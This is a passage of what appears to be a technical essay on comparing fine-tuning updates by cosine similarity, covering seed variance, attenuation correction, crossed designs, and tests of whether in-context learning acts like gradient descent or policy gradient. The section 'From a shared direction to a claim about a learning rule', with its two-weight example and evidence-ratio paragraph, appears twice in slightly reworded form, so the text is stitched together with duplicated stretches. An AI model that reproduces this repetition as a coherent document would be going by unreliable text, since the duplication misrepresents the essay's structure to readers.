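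The estimate that training varied the score about twice as much as the choice of questions did comes from comparing a range of 7.7 points with a margin of error of ±3.4. Comparing standard deviations instead, 4.4 points for training and about 1.7 for the questions, gives a ratio of 2.5. An error bar that covers only the choice of questions therefore leaves out the larger source of variation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many seeds a comparison would need. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 90% power, each recipe needs about

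n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 4.4, that is 11 runs per recipe for their largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, and 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. But three runs determine σ very poorly, and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the two ends of that interval, detecting 6.3 points would take three runs per recipe or about 400. The one accuracy effect that survived was a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. It is smaller than the gap between seeds, but it came from 15 independently trained models (p = 0.0008).

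### Are weight cosines steady enough for one seed?

Unlike a benchmark score, a cosine between weight updates averages over millions or billions of weights, so it often hardly changes from seed to seed. In the 50 CLIP runs of Jang and colleagues, the scatter of the weights implies that chance typically moves a cosine by 0.005 or less. With noise that small, the team's gap of 0.17 would reappear in every repetition.

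A steady cosine keeps the ranking from changing between seeds, but it doesn't correct for unequal reliability or shared noise. If A has a reliability of 0.64 and B has 0.16, the team gets cosines of 0.34 and 0.17 and names A every time. If X and A share a seed in each repetition, the shared noise also raises their cosine each time. The consistent results would make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

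*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the same point about correlations, noting that more observations alone do not remove the difference between the observed and the true value. Each weight acts as an observation in a cosine between updates, so a larger model can give a more precise estimate of the shrunken cosine without removing the shrinkage.

The choice of measure can help more than the size of the model. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, weight updates from two seeds had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.24, but descriptors of how training changed the match between images and text prompts had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. If two methods had reliabilities at opposite ends of each range, the more repeatable one would gain a 31% advantage in the weight comparison, since √(0.24 / 0.14) ≈ 1.31, but only 2% in the descriptor comparison. However, the two comparisons measure different things,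 because the descriptors describe what the model does with images and prompts rather than which weights changed.

### The crossed design

To separate the methods from the noise, a team can run every method at every seed. This *crossed design* needs at least two methods and several seeds. With X, A and B at four seeds each, the 12 runs give 66 cosines of three kinds:

| Pair of runs | Number | What the runs share, on average |
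|---|---|---|
| Same method, different seeds | 18 | The method's average update |
| Different methods, different seeds | 36 | Whatever the two average updates have in common |
| Different methods, same seed | 12 | The same, plus any shared noise |

The main comparison is between the first two rows. Both use different seeds, so a shared seed can't raise the agreement in either. Subtracting the second row's mean from the third row's mean estimates how much a shared seed raises agreement between methods. In the shared-seed example, X and A had a cosine of 0.425, which would have been 0.05 at different seeds.

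Brain-imaging researchers compare patterns of activity in a similar way. They commonly split the recordings into independent parts and correlate the patterns across parts (Ritchie, 2022). If the patterns are reliable, two samples of the same condition should be more similar than samples of two different conditions.

For each pair of methods, the team divides the mean between-method cosine by the geometric mean of the two within-method cosines. This reverses the attenuation. In the opening example, the result is

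| Pair | Mean cosine at different seeds | Divide by | Estimated true cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A | 0.34 | √(0.49 × 0.64) = 0.56 | 0.6 |
| X and B | 0.17 | √(0.49 × 0.16) = 0.28 | 0.6 |

If the norms vary between runs, it's better to average the inner products before calculating the ratio, because the derivation treats each method's norm as constant.

A smaller design of five runs can be enough if the cosines are steady. The team would train X once and A and B twice each, all at different seeds. X's reliability affects both comparisons equally, so the team needs to divide only by √r_A and √r_B, which would give 0.34 / 0.8 ≈ 0.42 and 0.17 / 0.4 ≈ 0.42. The equal results would show that A's lead came from its repeatability. This design wouldn't protect against noise in a few directions, because a single run of X might lie unusually close to either method.

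The team can also avoid division by averaging more runs of the noisier method. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of ten B runs has a reliability of 0.66, about the same as one A run. The cosine of X with this average would be 0.34, the same as its cosine with A. Unequal numbers of runs needn't weaken a significance test much. Chen and colleagues show that if two recipes didn't differ, the ranges of distances from the base for three runs of one and six of the other would fail to overlap in at most 1 in 42 experiments.

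Every method in the comparison, including controls, needs its own reruns. Altaf ran the swapped-label DPO control only once. If the control's update was less noisy than those of the real runs, it could overlap with a real run's update almost as much as two real runs' updates overlap with each other, even though the real and control updates differ in direction.

### When to divide by the reliabilities

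The correction works well when the reliabilities are far from zero, several pairs of runs give similar values for them, and the noise is independent. The reruns must also vary everything that differs between the X and A runs. Otherwise the reliabilities will be too high and the corrected cosine too low.

Near-zero reliabilities make the corrected cosine unstable. Suppose two methods each have a within-method cosine of 0.026 and their between-method cosine is 0.02. The corrected value is 0.02 / 0.026 ≈ 0.77. If both within-method estimates were off by 0.01, the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.25. If one within-method estimate is zero or negative, the correction is undefined. The only remedy is more runs, either to measure the reliabilities more precisely or to average the updates before comparing them.

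The same difficulty arises in brain imaging. In *Testing hypotheses about correlations between brain activation patterns*, Diedrichsen, Fu and colleagues note that many studies describe the patterns for two conditions as overlapping but partly distinct. Noise biases the correlation between two patterns strongly toward zero, so even identical patterns would appear partly distinct. The paper estimates the noise-free correlation by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed data most probable. A team comparing training methods could make the same mistake if it took any cosine below 1 as evidence that two methods differ.

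Correlated noise makes the correction harmful. In the shared-seed example, dividing X and A's cosine of 0.425 by √(0.25 × 0.25) gives 1.7, although the true cosine is 0.2. No cosine can exceed 1, so this result is a clear sign that an assumption has failed. Less shared noise would be harder to notice, because a noise correlation of 0.1 would give a corrected value of 0.5, which looks reasonable.

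A corrected cosine slightly above 1 can be due to chance. If two methods have the same average direction, the estimates will scatter around 1, with about half above it. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such a value as 1.0. When comparing training methods, it's safer to report the unrounded value too, because rounding 1.7 down to 1.0 would hide a warning sign and seem to prove that the methods are identical.

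Schumacker also lists cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. Corrected correlations aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones, so the team can't compare a corrected 0.6 for X and A with an uncorrected 0.17 for X and B. Corrected correlations also aren't suited to hypothesis tests, because dividing by an uncertain number adds uncertainty that the usual tests don't account for. The team can use the corrected cosine to estimate how similar two methods are, and shuffle the labels of whole runs to test whether the methods differ.

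The correction applies to the average updates of methods, not to individual checkpoints. The uncorrected cosine of 0.34 measures how closely the weights of the particular X model the team plans to release moved in the same direction as those of a particular A model.

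## From a shared direction to a claim about a learning rule

Suppose the team from the opening example has run the crossed design and found a true cosine of 0.6 between X and A and 0.3 between X and B. It now knows that X's average update points more toward A's than toward B's. "X works like A" is a stronger claim, about the *learning rule*, the procedure that turns training data or feedback into a change in the model.

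Nobody needs a cosine to identify the rule if the training code settles the question. Researchers infer a rule from its effects when they can't see it directly, for example when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, or when they ask how the brain learns. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The model's change has nearly the same direction as the change that rule A produces.
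2. The agreement is higher than other rules would give.
3. Nothing except the rule explains the excess.

Therefore, the model learned by rule A.

A learning rule is difficult to infer from one update. The rule is a function from data to changes in the model, and an update is its value for one dataset. Two rules can produce nearly the same update on one dataset and different updates on others.

### Two rules with almost the same update

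Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and it multiplies each of two input values by its weight and adds the products. Its two training examples are the input (1, 0) with target 2 and the input (1, 1) with target 4. One rule takes a single step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with learning rate 1. Since the weights start at zero, this step is the average of target times input, or ½ × [2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (1, 1)] = (3, 2). Another rule, least squares, finds the weights that fit both examples exactly, which are (2, 2).

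These updates have a cosine of 0.98. But suppose we raise the first target from 2 to 3 and ask both models about the new input (1, 2):

| Rule | Update | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction after raising the first target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (3, 2) | 7 | 7.5 |
| Least squares | (2, 2) | 6 | 5 |

The direction of the update hardly distinguishes the two rules, but changing one target does, because the change raises the prediction under a single gradient step and lowers it under least squares. Least squares must still fit the second example, so a larger first weight forces a smaller second weight, whereas a single gradient step has no such constraint.

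Fine-tuning has similar cases. For example, the updates from SFT and from a loss that weights answers by reward have a cosine of 0.967. One rule can also give several directions. If gradient descent continues from (3, 2), it converges to (2, 2), so both updates in the table can come from gradient descent with different numbers of steps. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out A, and anyone who claims that a model learned by A has to specify which version of A they mean.

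The strength of the evidence for rule A depends on the probability of seeing this much agreement if the model learned by A, divided by the probability if it learned some other way. If A gives a cosine above 0.5 nine times out of ten and a rival rule B does so eight times out of ten, that result favours A over B by a factor of only about 1.1. Reruns of A help estimate the numerator, and runs of rival rules help estimate the denominator. Random vectors estimate the denominator only for the hypothesis that the runs' directions are unrelated, which nobody believes.

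## From a shared direction to a claim about a learning rule

Suppose the team from the opening example has run the crossed design and found a true cosine of 0.6 between X and A and 0.3 between X and B. The team knows that X's average update points more toward A's than toward B's. "X works like A" is a stronger claim because it is about the *learning rule*, the procedure that turns training data or feedback into a change in the model.

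Nobody needs a cosine to identify the rule if the training code settles the question. Researchers infer a rule from its effects when they can't see it directly, for example when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, or when they ask how the brain learns. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The model's change has nearly the same direction as the change that rule A produces.
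2. The agreement is higher than other rules would give.
3. Nothing except the rule explains the excess.

Therefore, the model learned by rule A.

A learning rule is a function from data to changes, and one update is the value of that function for only one dataset. Two learning rules can produce nearly the same update on that dataset and different updates on others.

### Two rules with almost the same update

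A model with two weights, both starting at zero, multiplies each of two input values by its own weight and adds the products. Its two training examples are the input (1, 0) with target 2 and the input (1, 1) with target 4. One learning rule takes a single step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with learning rate 1. Since the weights start at zero, this step is the average of target times input, or ½ × [2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (1, 1)] = (3, 2). Another rule, least squares, finds the weights that fit both examples exactly, which are (2, 2).

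These updates have a cosine of 0.98. But suppose we raise the first target from 2 to 3 and ask both models about the new input (1, 2):

| Rule | Update | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction after raising the first target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (3, 2) | 7 | 7.5 |
| Least squares | (2, 2) | 6 | 5 |

The same change to the data raises one rule's prediction and lowers the other's. Least squares must still fit the second example, so a larger first weight forces a smaller second weight, while a single gradient step has no such constraint. Changing one target therefore distinguishes the two rules, which the direction of the update hardly does.

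Fine-tuning has similar cases. For example, the updates from SFT and from a loss that weights answers by reward have a cosine of 0.967. One rule can also give several directions. If gradient descent continues from (3, 2), it converges to (2, 2), so both updates in the table can come from gradient descent with different numbers of steps. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out A, and anyone who claims that a model learned by A has to specify which version of A.

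The strength of the evidence depends on the probability of seeing this much agreement if the model learned by A, divided by the probability if it learned some other way. If A gives a cosine above 0.5 90% of the time and B does 80% of the time, such a cosine favours A by a factor of only 1.1. Reruns of A help estimate the numerator, and runs of rival rules help estimate the denominator. Random vectors estimate the denominator only for a rival that nobody considers plausible.

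### Does a prompt act like fine-tuning?

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose that it is a hidden form of fine-tuning, in which the model performs gradient descent on itself as it processes the prompt.

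Their theoretical argument concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each earlier token i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the current token has a query q. If we leave out the softmax, the step that normalises the attention weights, the examples in the prompt contribute

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

The sum in brackets acts like a change ΔW to a weight matrix. A gradient step on a linear layer also has this form, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is an input and eᵢ is the error signal for its output. This resemblance is weak evidence that the prompt performs gradient descent, because any matrix can be written as a sum of such products. The values vᵢ would also have to behave like error signals, and the algebra doesn't establish that they do.

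Dai and colleagues therefore compared the two processes in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification tasks. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, and also fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example. For each test question, they recorded the output of every attention layer at the last token under three conditions: with no examples (zero-shot), with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. They scaled each output to length 1, subtracted the zero-shot output from the other two, and took the cosine between the two differences.

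Averaged over questions, layers and tasks, the cosine was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger. It was about zero for randomly generated changes. Dai and colleagues concluded that prompting and fine-tuning tend to change attention outputs in the same direction.

They also found that prompting corrected most of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But prompting got about 76% of all questions right on average, so a large overlap was likely even if the two processes had nothing in common. On SST2, a sentiment task, the smaller model's overlap was 91.8% and its overall accuracy was 92.7%. The extra overlap on other tasks may come from easy questions that almost any improvement would fix.

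The fine-tuning setup also differed between tasks. For each task, Dai and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy, and these rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2. They chose the set of examples in a similar way, from seven random seeds. The reported cosines therefore don't show whether the agreement would hold with another learning rate or another set of examples.

### Untrained models score as high

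Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the smaller model with a more demanding control, a model with random weights. Models acquire in-context learning during pretraining, so a model with random weights doesn't have it. If such a model scores as high as a pretrained one, a high score is not evidence that a model has learned to perform gradient descent.

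They computed the cosine without scaling the outputs first and averaged over three seeds. SST2, SST5 and MR are sentiment tasks, Subj asks whether a sentence is subjective, and CB asks whether one statement follows from another:

| Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Untrained except for embeddings and layer norms | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

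The pretrained and untrained models both average 0.09. An untrained network still mixes the example tokens into its attention outputs, and fine-tuning on the same tokens may push those outputs in a similar direction for reasons unrelated to learning from the prompt.

The result is less clear for a second measure, the cosine between changes in the attention weights. The pretrained model averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. Most of that gap comes from SST5, where the values are 0.31 and 0.05.

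### How scaling creates agreement

Deutch and colleagues also point out that the original measure can make two unrelated changes look related, because it scales the outputs to length 1 before subtracting.

Let z be the zero-shot output. Suppose the prompt adds a random vector r to it and fine-tuning adds another random vector r′. In a space with many dimensions, r, r′ and z are nearly perpendicular. Let r and r′ each have squared length 3‖z‖². By Pythagoras, both changed outputs have length √(1 + 3) × ‖z‖ = 2‖z‖. Scaling everything to length 1 and subtracting gives

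(z + r)/(2‖z‖) - z/‖z‖ = (r - z)/(2‖z‖)

for the prompt and (r′ - z)/(2‖z‖) for fine-tuning. Both differences now contain -z. The product (r - z) · (r′ - z) is ‖z‖², because all the other terms are zero, and each factor has length 2‖z‖. The cosine is therefore

‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ × 2‖z‖) = 1/4,

although r and r′ have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the differences would be r and r′, with cosine 0.

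This artefact grows as the outputs move further. If both unrelated changes make the output L times as long, the same steps give a cosine of (1 - 1/L)/2. The cosine is 0.15 when the changes are as long as z, and it approaches 0.5 as they grow. A higher learning rate could therefore raise the score without making fine-tuning more like prompting.

When Deutch and colleagues scaled the outputs, the average over six tasks was 0.187, almost exactly the original result. Without scaling, it fell to 0.102. Two unrelated changes that made the output 1.6 times as long would give 0.187. The random baseline in the original study scored about zero, so it did not reveal the problem.

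### The missing ceiling

A cosine of 0.10 may be close to the highest value we could expect, even though it sounds low. To find out, we would need to know the agreement, measured the same way, between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Deutch and colleagues report this.

The procedure has little randomness, because it trains existing weights for one pass in a fixed order. A useful rerun would therefore have to draw new examples from the same task or at least reorder them. The examples in the prompt should be varied in the same way, since two sets may shift the model in different directions. If reruns of each kind had a cosine of 0.1 with one another, attenuation would reduce perfect agreement between the average changes to 0.1, and the observed 0.10 would be as high as we could expect. If they had a cosine of 0.8, the observed 0.10 would imply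 a true cosine of only about 0.13. These figures assume independent noise, but the prompt and the fine-tuning run used the same examples, which could raise the observed cosine.

Without this ceiling, a low score is weak evidence for or against the claim. The untrained control doesn't solve this problem, because pretrained and untrained models may have different ceilings. A score of 0.09 in both could be nearly perfect agreement for one and a small fraction of the possible agreement for the other. Measuring both ceilings should take little compute, since the whole project by Deutch and colleagues took the equivalent of 12 hours on one GPU.

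The closest available figure compares two versions of gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues noticed that ordinary gradient descent changes each layer using error signals from later layers, whereas examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through earlier layers, a restriction they call *layer causality*. This difference is a better objection to the original claim than a low cosine, because it concerns the information each process can use. It doesn't disprove the claim, since a transformer could in principle simulate the training of a smaller one inside its forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do so.

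They designed a version of gradient descent that respects the restriction. Each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that prediction's error. This version's average cosine with in-context learning was 0.167, compared with 0.102 for ordinary gradient descent. But the cosine between the two versions was only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most tasks, so even if in-context learning followed one of them exactly, its cosine with the other could still be 0.1.

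Another possible reason the layer-by-layer version scored higher is that its gradients were much larger, yet Deutch and colleagues reused learning rates chosen for ordinary gradient descent. They leave the effect of the learning rate on the scores to future work.

### A toy setting with a nearly exact answer

The case for gradient descent is much stronger in a simpler setting. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do linear regression. The prompt contains inputs xᵢ with their targets yᵢ, followed by a new input x whose target the model has to predict.

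Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on half the mean squared error leads to the prediction

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where η is the learning rate and N is the number of examples. In the two-weight example, this is ½ × (2 × 1 + 4 × 3) = 7, as before. An attention layer without softmax computes the same sum, up to a constant, if its keys are the inputs xᵢ, its query is x and its values are the targets yᵢ. So von Oswald and colleagues could write down weights that make one layer perform exactly one gradient step.

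That proves only that a transformer can implement gradient descent. To see whether training finds this solution, they trained a layer on a stream of new regression problems, most with ten examples of ten input values each, and repeated this with five seeds. The trained layer had the same loss as a step of gradient descent, and the linear models the two produced had a cosine similarity of almost 1. After they corrected for rescalings that don't affect the output, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. Mixing the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged, and the trained layer still matched gradient descent on inputs with a different scale from those in training.

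In this setting, a cosine can rule out some rival learning rules. With ten noise-free examples of ten inputs each, least squares recovers the true weights exactly. Given how the inputs vary, those weights should have a cosine of about 0.7 with a single gradient step, so a cosine near 1 with that step rules out least squares.

It does not rule out every rival rule. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a related rule that multiplies the gradient by a matrix that can correct for inputs with unequal variances. All the input values in the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues had the same variance, so for a single layer there was nothing to correct and the two rules would be the same. Inputs with different variances would distinguish them.

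This success also doesn't carry over to the claim about GPT models. The toy models were trained on regression from examples, whereas GPT models were trained to predict ordinary text. And "gradient descent" means different things in the two cases, as Deutch and colleagues point out. The toy transformer updates a small linear model that exists only in its activations, while Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model in effect updates its own weights.

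### Scores in the prompt as policy gradient

A more recent version of the argument replaces gradient descent on examples with reinforcement learning. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, show a model eight of its own answers to one prompt, each with a numerical score, and ask for a better answer. They compare the effect with REINFORCE, a simple member of the policy-gradient family that also includes GRPO. A REINFORCE step changes the weights by

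(η/N) Σ (rᵢ - b) ∇log π(yᵢ),

where rᵢ is the score of answer yᵢ, π(yᵢ) is the answer's probability, and b is a baseline such as the average score.

Kaneko and Baldwin construct attention weights that add up the answers in proportion to their scores. They present this as proof that a transformer can do something like REINFORCE, not that pretrained models use this construction. The construction matches REINFORCE exactly only in a simplified model with scores centred on their average.

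The two processes were compared in real models by measuring how the scored prompt changed the log-probability of each of the eight answers, and how one REINFORCE step on the same answers changed it. Each process gives a list of eight changes, and the cosine similarity between the two lists exceeded 0.45 for every combination of model and task.

The main text supports this figure with a bootstrap test (p < 0.01). If the baseline is zero, it is easy to exceed. Two random lists of eight numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.35, positive or negative, but an average over 100 prompts with five samples each would usually fall within a few hundredths of zero. It would be more useful to know how high the cosine would be under other learning rules, and two ordinary mechanisms could produce a value like 0.45.

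One is a general rise in the probability of all eight answers. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, so putting the answers in the prompt may cause this rise. A REINFORCE step with positive scores and no baseline also causes it. If every change in both lists is a common rise plus unrelated variation of the same typical size, the cosine between the lists is about 0.5.

The other explanation is that both processes favour high scores. Kaneko and Baldwin had already found rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.74 between the scores and the changes that the prompt caused. A training step that raises each answer in proportion to its score would therefore be likely to give cosines in roughly that range, as would many other rules that favour better answers. Comparing the prompt's effect with one SFT step on the best answer, or one SFT step on all eight, would show whether REINFORCE fits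 better than those SFT steps.

Kaneko and Baldwin ran a control for the rank correlation by shuffling the score labels. The correlation fell to between -0.03 and 0.04, and they conclude that the model follows the displayed numbers. Their conclusion is justified if they correlated the changes with the answers' original scores. If they used the shuffled scores instead, a correlation near zero would mean that the model ignored the numbers.

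Two further results are compatible with REINFORCE but not specific to it. The effect on each answer shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N as the prompt grew to N answers. The theory predicts this, but attention weights add up to 1, so an average answer's share shrinks as 1/N under almost any rule. Kaneko and Baldwin also set the activations at the score tokens to zero, one layer at a time, and the correlation with the scores dropped most in the late layers. This is good evidence that the model uses the scores, but it doesn't test how.

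### Five seeds can repeat one mistake

Agreement across seeds can't establish that the learning rule alone explains a result. A series of studies on the visual cortex shows why. Leutenegger trained small image networks with four learning rules: backpropagation (the usual way to compute gradients), feedback alignment (which sends errors back through fixed random weights), predictive coding (which uses local prediction errors) and STDP (which uses the relative timing of simulated nerve impulses). Each rule had five seeds.

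Leutenegger compared the networks with V1, the first cortical area for vision, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA measures how much a network's responses differ between the two images in every pair from a set of 720, then correlates these differences with the corresponding ones from brain scans of three people.

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) reported that training lowered the match with V1 from about 0.10 to 0.022 under backpropagation, but only to 0.064 under predictive coding. The match was higher under predictive coding at all five seeds, and the paper said this consistency "confirms" a systematic difference between learning rules.

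The difference came from a bug in the evaluation code for predictive coding and STDP, which left a normalisation step in training mode and hid the drift the study was meant to measure. With the bug repaired and one fixed layer compared with V1, predictive coding lowered the match by 0.040 and backpropagation by 0.031, so the ranking reversed. Predictive coding changed its first layer's filters by only about 2%, so even the repaired result may reflect accumulated normalisation statistics rather than the learning rule.

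A new seed doesn't change the evaluation code, the image size or the measure, so a flaw in any of these recurs in every run. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), untrained networks beat backpropagation by 0.031 at V1, more than five times the largest standard deviation across seeds in early visual areas (0.006). But the networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide and were compared on images of 224 pixels, and this mismatch was the same for every seed.

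*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, August 2026) varied the image size. The untrained network's lead disappeared at 32 pixels. The ranking of learning rules also changed, with backpropagation scoring higher than STDP at 32 pixels (0.046 versus 0.042) but lower at 224 (0.023 versus 0.027).

The effect of image size then turned out to depend on the analysis. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), predicting each brain response from the network's features with ridge regression, instead of comparing lists of differences, put backpropagation ahead at every seed:

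| Analysis | Untrained minus backpropagation | Seeds with untrained ahead |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 224 pixels | +0.030 | 5 of 5 |
| RSA, 32 pixels | -0.001 | 3 of 5 |
| Ridge regression, 224 pixels | -0.021 to -0.045 | 0 of 5 |

All five seeds agreed in two of these analyses, but on opposite answers. Of 28 distinct versions of RSA, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured backpropagation and 14 were inconclusive. Leutenegger traced the original advantage to a pattern of brain responses common to all the images. Subtracting that pattern cut the gap from 0.030 to 0.005. Like the -z in the in-context comparison, the pattern was present in every measurement and created a difference that looked like a finding.

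A more robust result came from LOC, an area that responds to objects. Backpropagation scored higher there than no training in all 36 combinations of analysis choices, although the interval for the difference excluded zero in only 20. The four learning rules did not differ reliably from one another in that area, so even this result concerns training in general.

### Tests on which the rules disagree

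Better evidence comes from cases where A and its rivals make different predictions, for example about whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on all the examples at once adds up their gradients, so their order can't matter. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to order and change LLaMA-7B's outputs differently. They consider the equivalence of the two an open hypothesis.

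Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent with one step per example, the version that Dai and colleagues used, does depend on order. This keeps the hypothesis viable and makes it testable. If a prompt works like this kind of fine-tuning, reordering the examples should shift the answers in the same way under prompting and fine-tuning. The test is the cosine between the shift under prompting and the shift under fine-tuning, since anything that stays the same in both orders cancels.

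Researchers could also test the effect of changing one label. In the two-weight example, the updates had a cosine of 0.98, but raising one target had opposite effects on the prediction. Researchers could change one example's label in a prompt, measure the effect on many test questions, and compare it with the effect of changing the same label before fine-tuning. To test the policy-gradient claim, they could change the scores but keep their order, for example by raising the best score from 78 to 95. Under REINFORCE, this should produce a larger push toward that answer, while a model that imitates the top-ranked answer should hardly respond.

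The agreement should also hold under changes that don't matter under rule A. The learning rate doesn't affect the direction of a single gradient step. It can affect the combined direction of several steps, but that direction converges as the learning rate becomes small. If a prompt agrees with fine-tuning only at the learning rate that gives the best accuracy, both may just be moving toward good answers. New examples, other tasks and other base models provide similar checks, as long as the researchers choose the measure and the learning rate before looking at the cosines.

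The team studying X can run such a test by comparing two training steps rather than interpreting one. Suppose A is DPO, B is SFT on the preferred answers, and X also learns from preference pairs. Swapping the preferred and dispreferred answers in every pair exactly reverses DPO's first step, giving a cosine of -1 between the original and swapped steps. SFT's first step after the swap would raise the probability of the originally dispreferred answers. Since both sets of answers respond to the same prompts in much the same format, the two SFT steps would probably have a positive cosine. The team can train X for one step on the original pairs and, with the same seed, one step on the swapped pairs, then see which prediction holds.
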